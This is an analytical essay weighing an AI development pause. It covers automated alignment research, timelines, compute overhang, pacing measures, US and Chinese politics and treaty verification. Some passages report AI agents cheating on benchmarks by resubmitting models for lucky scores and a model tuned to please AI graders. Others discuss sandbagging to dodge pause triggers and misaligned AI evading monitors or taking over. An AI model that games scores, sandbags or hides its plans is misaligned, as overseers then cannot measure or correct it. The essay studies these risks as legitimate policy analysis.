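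Companies would need existing models to align more capable ones, and another experiment came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The early version then scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on a common index), so the result provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

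Wen and colleagues found something similar in their earlier study, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers.

All these tasks came with a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, LessWrong, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Some of the most important problems are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

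AI does much worse at that kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write proposals for safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals with a confident preference and a score difference of at least two points out of five. On these fairly clear cases, they estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

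The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test in November on newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. There is no sign that models are getting better at this, although they improved at almost everything else during those months. It would be rash to conclude that they are getting worse, because the test had so few pairs that the original scores had a margin of error of about ten points either way.

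The human results are at least as worrying. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the models were failing to match a rather unreliable standard. If experts can barely agree on which safety projects are worth doing, some of the extra time will go to the wrong ones.

In one test, AI was better than human experts at designing experiments that make AI more capable. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Each model planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

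These results don't quite show that automation speeds up the dangerous research more than the safety research, as a pause advocate might conclude, because the two tests set different tasks. In TasteVal the model had a fixed problem and could learn from each result, whereas in TASTE it had to judge a written proposal with no feedback. AI may also be weak at choosing projects in every field. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals in four research areas with what people in those areas went on to publish, and found that the AI agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

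Still, poor judgement probably does less harm in capabilities research, where a researcher can try a bad idea, see a low score and move on. Chen and colleagues themselves fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They warn that the harder alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test of a correction slow and expensive.

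*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe that a severely misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. Chen and colleagues caught AI agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods they checked, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none of it affected the reported results. But those agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's latest model as very good at producing what an AI grader will like and poor at working out what the user wanted. A year of safety research by such a model might make people more confident without making them safer.

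An incrementalist can cite the August study to argue that a short slowdown is now worth many years of human work, and that development had to continue after 2023 to produce the agents that make it worth that much. The second point is right about the past but is a weak reason to continue now, because the existing agents would remain available during a halt. Companies could set all of them to work on safety while capabilities stood still. A pause advocate can cite TASTE to argue that the hardest part of the work still moves at human speed. On present evidence, each side is correct about a different part of the work, and nobody knows how large each part is.

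### How soon will dangerous systems arrive?

The value of a pause also depends on timelines, or forecasts of when AI will become dangerous. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's views, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. A halt is urgent for someone who expects AI that soon, but there is hardly any time to negotiate one. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 sees plenty of time to negotiate, so a pause today seems likely to waste goodwill and the lead that careful companies have over the rest.

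Short timelines therefore don't always lead people to advocate a pause. A person who expects superintelligence next year and thinks a treaty would take three years might put all their effort into safety work that a company can do alone in the next few months.

The evidence of 2026 favours shorter timelines. METR, which evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. On 20 November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match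 or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, the best public models would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. The trend may not continue, and completing long software tasks with checkable answers is not the same as being able to cause a catastrophe. But a year's delay matters much more when capabilities grow this quickly than it did when they grew slowly.

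Evidence of recursive self-improvement is harder to interpret. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that AI cannot yet build a successor that builds its own successor in turn, all without human involvement, but that it may be able to in the near future. AI already speeds up parts of the work. In TasteVal, Sherburn found that the compute efficiency of frontier models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But when Sherburn measured the quality of the final results instead of how efficiently a model reached the human level, there was no acceleration, and that measure was still doubling every 14.6 months. The same experiment could therefore be used to argue for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on which measure is cited.

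Decker takes the opposite view to MIRI, claiming that there is "no realistic path to AI killing us all" for at least three years. The post was sponsored by Mechanize, the AI company whose founders wrote the attack on MIRI's theory, although Decker says the sponsorship did not influence it. The arguments are worth taking on their merits:

- An AI that wanted to survive would not kill everyone, because there are nowhere near enough robots to keep it running.
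- A sudden takeoff is unlikely, because each new generation of models has needed far more computing power than the last.
- A misaligned AI would have to pursue its plan for a long time without other AI models noticing.
- The remaining dangers are hacking that convinces the great powers they are at war, and people using AI to make biological weapons. Decker thinks neither is likely, and certainly not now.

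The point about robots holds for an AI that makes careful long-term plans, but not for one that does not care about surviving, and Decker elsewhere in the post likens the likely threat to a cancer, which kills the body it lives in. The argument from computing power has weakened since models began to get the same experimental results with less of it. Monitoring by other AI models works only if those models are reliable, and Decker's own third point is that nobody can be sure they are.

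Decker also predicts that by the time of GPT-8, people will find it silly to have paused for today's models, just as OpenAI's fears about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 look silly now. That may well be true, but the comparison would look equally apt the year before a real catastrophe, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to start worrying.

If Decker is right about the three years, and governments need two years to negotiate and enforce a halt, they have one year in which to start, and less if the talks go badly.

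### Should a pause wait for a warning sign?

A conditional pause is meant to avoid the problem of timing. It might start when a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there, and it would end once developers could show they had dealt with the risk.

Supporters made a strong case for a conditional pause in the 2023 debate. Researchers would get to study the more powerful models that exist by then. The pause might also last longer, since clearer evidence of danger should make governments and the public more willing to maintain it. More people can support a rule against building dangerous systems than a ban on everything above today's level, and nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. A conditional pause is also less wasteful if timelines turn out to be long, because it won't begin until it is needed.

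The reply is that people may notice the warning sign too late. Häggström's driver has this problem, because a plan to brake at the edge of the canyon fails if fog hides the edge. Models are becoming harder to measure, as METR says in its title, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. A rule requiring a pause once progress in experimental research sped up sharply would have been triggered in 2026 under Sherburn's first measure but not under the second. Companies would have had a strong incentive to prefer the second. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, and Mowshowitz lists this among the things to worry about with OpenAI's latest model.

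Even a perfect test leaves a delay between the warning and the halt, while people check the result, argue about it and make everyone stop. The trigger has to be low enough to allow for that delay. If capabilities double every *d* months and stopping takes *L* months, a trigger at the dangerous level is too high by a factor of:

**2^(*L*/*d*)**

With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons grow by a factor of about 3 during a delay of six months, 10 during a year and 100 during two years. Suppose, for illustration, that AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of a person's work. A halt that took a year to arrange would have to be triggered at about 200 hours, and one that took two years at about 20 hours, which public models have already passed.

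Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, or whether time horizons are the right way to measure it. But someone who supports conditional pauses in principle may conclude, given how slowly they believe governments move, that the condition has already been met. Agreeing on the tests, inspectors and penalties beforehand would let governments act faster, which is how a later trigger could be made safe. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for such tools, and a pause advocate who expects to need them sooner has just as much reason to want them built.

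## Would progress catch up as soon as a pause ended?

AI progress would probably speed up after a pause, but it is unlikely to catch up fully at once. How much it caught up would depend mainly on what the pause had stopped. If companies were barred only from training more capable models, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and those improvements would all take effect at once when the pause ended.

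For some people who fear a catastrophe, that is reason enough to oppose a pause. They would rather pass through the dangerous levels of capability slowly, with time to study each one, than pause for two years and then pass through them in a few months.

### How an overhang builds up

A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training algorithms use that power. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute. A company that doubles both has four times the effective compute.

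An overhang builds up in four steps:

1. Governments forbid companies to train more capable models.
2. Chipmakers continue to make faster and cheaper chips, and researchers continue to find more efficient algorithms by experimenting on small models.
3. Governments lift the ban.
4. Companies put all the new chips and algorithms into their next training runs, and capability jumps.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the jump is worrying because developers would face a system much more powerful than any they had seen. With gradual progress, they can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems first.

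Suppose that the computing power available for training grows 2.5 times a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. During a pause of *T* years, the effective compute that companies could use grows by a factor of:

**(2.5 × 3)^*T***

That is 7.5 after one year, about 56 after two and about 24,000 after five. A long pause that suddenly collapsed could therefore be far more dangerous than a short one. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett raised this as one of his objections to an indefinite pause.

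The scope of the halt matters as much as its length. A ban on training runs above a certain size isn't a complete halt, because companies can still use better algorithms in runs of the permitted size. Models would go on improving during the ban, though more slowly, and only the growth in computing power would be left over for the end. On the same assumptions, this is what different halts would leave after two years:

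| What the halt covers | Growth in effective compute during the halt | Jump available when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a fixed size | 9 times | 6.25 times |
| All training of more capable models | none | 56 times |
| All such training, plus chip production | none | 9 times |
| All such training, plus algorithm research | none | 6.25 times |
| All three | none | none |

A halt that covers all three leaves no overhang. It is also the hardest to enforce, since people can think about algorithms without a data centre.

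### Would AI advance faster, or end up further ahead?

People often confuse the claim that AI would advance faster than usual after a pause with the claim that it would end up more advanced than if there had been no pause.

Suppose companies need six months to make full use of the 56-fold backlog. They also benefit from the usual new progress during those months, so they make two and a half years of progress in half a year, five times the normal speed. By the end they have caught up to where they would have been without the pause, but until then they are behind. In this example, the first claim is true and the second is false.

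In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman explains that AI would advance faster than usual after a pause only if the limit ended suddenly and companies could catch up with the old trend. Governments can avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps, or by replacing it with safety tests for each large training run. It is less clear whether companies could catch up. Stein-Perlman thinks the result would be somewhere between full catch-up and resuming at the old rate, but doesn't know where.

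There are good reasons to doubt that progress would fully catch up. Companies learn from each generation of models how to train the next, so a very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size the year before. Better models also lead to further progress by speeding up research and bringing in revenue, investors, talented staff and data about how people use them. A pause would weaken all of these effects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that the time between starting a project and releasing a product gets longer as the computing power required grows. A company that tried to skip two years of scaling would face the added delay all at once, though the delay would be shorter if it already had the chips installed.

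A pause could leave AI further ahead only if it made chips or algorithms improve faster than they would have otherwise. Companies denied bigger training runs might put more effort into efficiency. Stein-Perlman finds this implausible, because staff are hard to move from one kind of work to the other and companies already had strong reasons to look for better algorithms. Some improvements also appear, or become worth using, only at larger scale.

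Progress might more plausibly catch up if an emergency ended the pause. A LessWrong commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested that a war would probably end a pause, and that governments would then develop AI as fast as they could. Even so, the commenter thought AI would be less advanced at any later date than if nobody had paused. An arms race could make up for the lost progress, but only if it drew in much more money and effort than companies would have invested anyway.

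But the first claim alone is a problem for pause advocates. AI could arrive later and still be more dangerous if people had less time to study it just before it became able to cause a catastrophe. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before this period might not lengthen it, and might even shorten it. The essay favors a limit that rises over time, at a rate governments can adjust as they learn more.

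Two of the critics' favourite objections, that a pause creates an overhang and that it makes a careful developer lose its lead, also weaken each other. The more completely the developer can catch up afterwards, the less of its lead it permanently loses. If progress resumes at the old rate, a two-year pause sets the developer back the full two years, but there is no overhang to worry about. A critic can believe both objections to some degree, but shouldn't count both at full strength.

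### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical precedents and found no good ones. Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. An overhang should appear as a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, such as a law or a war, and then rapid growth back to the trend.

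The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other things, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime because air forces wanted jets. Private buyers could get jet engines fairly easily after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Two years of very fast progress followed, but the record never quite returned to its old trend and soon stalled again. Land speed racing was also a hobby on which few people spent much money, so nobody had a strong reason to fit a jet engine sooner.

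The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, but the pause had a technical cause. One new generation of cable needed three inventions to work together, while most earlier ones had needed only one. Prohibition was a real ban on alcohol in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933 and was then completely reversed. Heninger could not find data on the cost of making alcohol before and after, but Americans drank less afterwards than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

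Supporters of nuclear power think looser regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, to the level of the 1960s. A full overhang would imply that costs would fall further, to where they would be if the rapid improvement of the 1960s had continued ever since, but supporters don't expect that.

Readers suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars, as a possible example. Aircraft improved while the treaty was in force, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger found signs of an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. The tonnage figures were also unreliable, in places by a factor of ten, and countries at war build more ships whether or not a treaty has just expired.

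Heninger concludes that an overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation. The several hundred graphs are useful evidence, but weaker than their number suggests. Most of them don't test the theory, because they don't show a pause imposed from outside and later lifted, with the important inputs improving in the meantime. The one case that clearly met those conditions showed a burst of rapid growth.

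The search is more informative about how rarely the conditions arise. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily stopped experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The Asilomar conference replaced the ban with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a paused industry, and the workers are slower to return. Some people, including wolajacy (2026) in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fear that investment in AI would never recover.

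AI may still differ from these technologies. A reader on the AI Impacts blog objected that AI progress may be limited by computing power rather than by research, the usual bottleneck for a technology, and that computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger replied that a pause would also slow chip development, because AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips. Racing cars, by contrast, had no effect on the market for jet engines.

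That answer depends on what companies are allowed to do during the pause. Under Hendrycks' proposal, they could keep selling access to their existing models, so they would still need many chips. That would protect the industry from collapse, but it would also preserve much of the overhang.

### How far does algorithmic progress depend on computing power?

In the worked example, algorithms kept improving threefold a year during the pause. That rate is too high if researchers need a lot of computing power to discover better algorithms. They usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and many ideas that help small models fail on large ones.

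*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the computing power available for experiments. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, AI time horizons also grow half as fast. At METR's current rate, they would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. But the assumption is disputable, because it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI models improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

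More recently, METR estimated in November that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below 50%. A company has a strong reason to buy more computing power when its researchers become more productive, and METR attributed some of the progress from this extra power to AI.

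Tadepalli illustrates the point with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour includes the work of both people and AI:

**Speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If a government cut research compute to a tenth and labour stayed the same, algorithms would improve at about 35% of their previous speed. In the two-year example, they would become 2.2 times as efficient instead of 9 times. If chips kept improving as before, the jump when the pause ended would be about 14-fold instead of 56-fold.

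By the same formula, a limit could fail if labour grew enough. Ten times as much labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast, which more than cancels the cut. AI models can supply labour on that scale, but they also need computing power to run. A limit on research compute therefore works much better if it covers running the AI models that do research as well as their experiments.

### Which partial measures would delay dangerous AI?

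The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several measures short of a pause. Lifland gives figures for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) also roughly estimate the effect of capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research.

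| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | about a year to the intelligence explosion |

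The pretraining delay is a small-scale pause, and in the project's model progress catches up almost completely. The company keeps improving its algorithms during the delay and starts the run six weeks later with better ones, so only 2 or 3 of the 42 days (about 5–7%) persist as a delay. More of the delay from the waiting periods persists because they slow the research itself.

They still slow it only moderately. At METR's doubling time, a model that is 60 to 90 days old has a time horizon roughly 30–45% shorter than the newest model's. It is somewhat worse at research, but still very good. The delays to white-collar automation are longer, probably because the wait applies again to each new generation of models and because models improve faster as AI research becomes automated, which leaves a model of the same age further behind.

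These figures are probably more reliable as a ranking of the measures than as forecasts in days and weeks. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60–90 day estimate generous. Amodei proposed the wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing many modest upgrades. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, so it may not last as long as the estimate assumes. The results also depend heavily on how much research needs computing power, which Tadepalli and METR disagree about.

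The ranking weakens the case for limits that apply only to pretraining, such as those OpenAI proposes on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledges that these limits would miss progress made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version useful but weaker than other measures, partly because companies could game the score. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would score badly at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

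Larsen and Dean's cap is much stronger. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research before the cap. They would move the excess to serving customers, safety research and detecting misuse. If labour stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula suggests that cutting the share from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress. The real effect should be larger, because the cap would also leave less computing power to run AI researchers.

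But the cap would create its own overhang. The chips would keep accumulating in the company's data centres, and if the cap ended, managers could return them to research almost immediately. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

### Should rules limit computing power or risk?

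One way to enforce the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers is to require a safety case, an argument that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it addresses their concerns.

A limit on risk has an advantage over a cap on computing power, which slows careful and careless companies alike. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a risk limit enforced by independent assessors would be the best system if governments could run it well. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and could continue wherever the case for safety was strong. The article's example is a limit of 1% existential risk a month. That would still allow a risk of more than 11% over a year, so governments would have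 to choose the number carefully.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody can yet run such a system well, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

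Perfect auditors would not solve everything either. Thieves can steal a method that is dangerous in the wrong hands before the company that discovered it has built a model that any auditor would block. Rivals may also doubt a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now is easier to believe because it requires a sacrifice. A company that fears a bad result has less reason to run the tests most likely to reveal misbehaviour.

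For now, Westover would prefer a simple limit. Companies might have to do AI research with models at least six months old, or cut the computing power they use for research to 10% of its end-of-2026 level, or to zero. An auditor can check a date or a share of computing power more easily than a claim about what a new model will never do. But Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all such limits need verified accounts of how companies use their chips.

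A cap still requires someone to make difficult judgements about what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition, but they would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. If Belrose was right that safety and capabilities work are almost inseparable, much alignment research would have to compete for the permitted 15%.

Moving computing power to safety research can also reduce risk without delaying capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on did not delay capabilities, but in the main version of the model it reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk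 was lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

That challenges the view that delay matters most, but the result depends on how much the extra computing power improves safety. Gan had to assume this because nobody has measured it. If safety research is short of good judgement rather than chips, as the TASTE results suggest, the extra power would help less.

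The AI Futures Project has no strong preference between a cap and a waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period keeps the newest models out of AI research for longer. Hubinger would rather restrict how companies use new models internally, mostly as part of a system based on assessing risk.

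Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about when to rely on risk assessment. Lifland and colleagues would start with simple limits and move to assessment as governments learned to do it well. Amodei would rely on assessment sooner, which makes sense only if assessors can already recognise a dangerous model and have the power to stop it.

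## Could governments agree to a halt and enforce it?

Governments could not agree to a halt today, because neither the American nor the Chinese leadership wants one. If both wanted one, they could probably catch a large violation for at least the next few years, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories make. People who call a halt "infeasible" may doubt that the United States would want it, that China would agree to it, or that anyone could detect cheating. Political will can change in months, but detection gets harder every year that research continues, because better algorithms need fewer chips.

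### Would the United States want a halt?

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but it is much less clear that they want it to stop. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

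Polls conflict on whether Americans want to halt AI development. On 10 September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Opinion can hardly have reversed in a week, so the difference probably comes from what the pollsters asked. At the end of October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), though a person can hold that view and still want today's models to improve.

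Critics object that such answers are shallow. Someone asked whether to be careful with a technology that might kill everyone will probably say yes, but might hesitate if told that the risk was 1% and that AI could cure a parent's illness. Two polls on the president's handling of AI suggest that opinion is soft. In Labow's poll, 31% approved and 67% disapproved, leaving almost nobody undecided. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, 52% disapproved and 29% chose "not sure".

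The general direction of opinion looks more solid. In *Trump and AI*, 76% of voters wanted to prioritise safety and 12% innovation, and even Republicans favoured safety by 73% to 18%. A gap that wide would probably remain even if the question were substantially reworded. Support for a halt might fall, however, once opponents campaign on the harm it would do to jobs and share prices, which they have hardly begun to do.

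Politicians seem unsure too. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders' call to stop building machines that humans can't control (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). None embraced it, almost none criticised it, and about half didn't reply. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

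Congress has made considerable progress towards regulating AI, but not towards a halt. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

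| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Models must meet government standards |
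| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Republican backing | None formally | None | One member |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what pause advocates want. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At the current rate measured by METR, AI time horizons would double five times in that time, a 32-fold increase.

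Keeping the support of both parties is also hard. The original FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan is still talking to him. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Donald Trump can veto the bills they pass.

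Trump has softened on oversight without accepting a slowdown. In September he rejected the company leaders' calls, saying China would catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

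His administration has gone further than his speeches suggest. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, and the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The American government could evidently stop a company quickly if it wanted to, but this administration wants to supervise the AI race and win it.

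### Would China agree?

Chinese officials publicly described the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

That is weak evidence about how China would respond to an offer of a joint halt, because nobody had made one. Amodei's September essay called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and proposed to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. A Chinese official could reasonably read the essay as a plan for staying ahead. Guo's complaint also presented China as a defender of global AI governance, which leaves some room to negotiate.

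The two governments are already cooperating a little. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and it gives officials on both sides a reason to agree on what counts as a serious incident, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop anything. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow took nine years to get from a hotline, set up in 1963, to a treaty limiting their missiles, signed in 1972.

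Even if the United States and China both feared losing control of AI, that would not settle which of them ends up ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to win over Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. A halt has the same problem, because freezing everyone at today's level would preserve the American lead.

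How much trust a deal needs depends on what each government thinks would happen if it won the race. Suppose a government believes there is a probability *p* that the other side will keep its word. It does better by halting if:

***p* × (both halt) + (1 − *p*) × (only we halt) > *p* × (only we race) + (1 − *p*) × (both race)**

Suppose, for illustration, that a mutual halt is worth 100, a mutual race 40, and halting while the other side secretly races 20. The table shows how the result depends on the value of racing while the other side halts.

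| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|
| 80 | More than 50% |
| 95 | More than 80% |
| 100 or more | No level is enough |

A leader who thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything values racing alone at more than 100, and would cheat even if the partner were certain to comply, unless the partner could detect the cheating and retaliate. A leader who shares MIRI's view that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, would value racing alone at close to zero and need very little trust in the partner. Persuading leaders that the danger is real therefore helps a treaty more than persuading them that the other side is honest.

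MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, depends on this hope. It concedes that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but expects leaders to act once they understand the risk. It also argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make them act. But a leader could accept that estimate and still fear a rival's victory more.

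### How would inspectors detect cheating?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability to attest to what another party does with AI, such as how much computing power it uses for training. Because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated, inspectors can track new chips from the factory, which is easier than searching the world for secret laboratories.

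The draft treaty starts with limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods from an approved list.
- Smaller runs are free of control.
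- Further training of models that already exist may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing chips through company reports, sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, then move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. Inspectors would need constant physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspectors.

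The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cheat would have to either wait that long or hide many small clusters.

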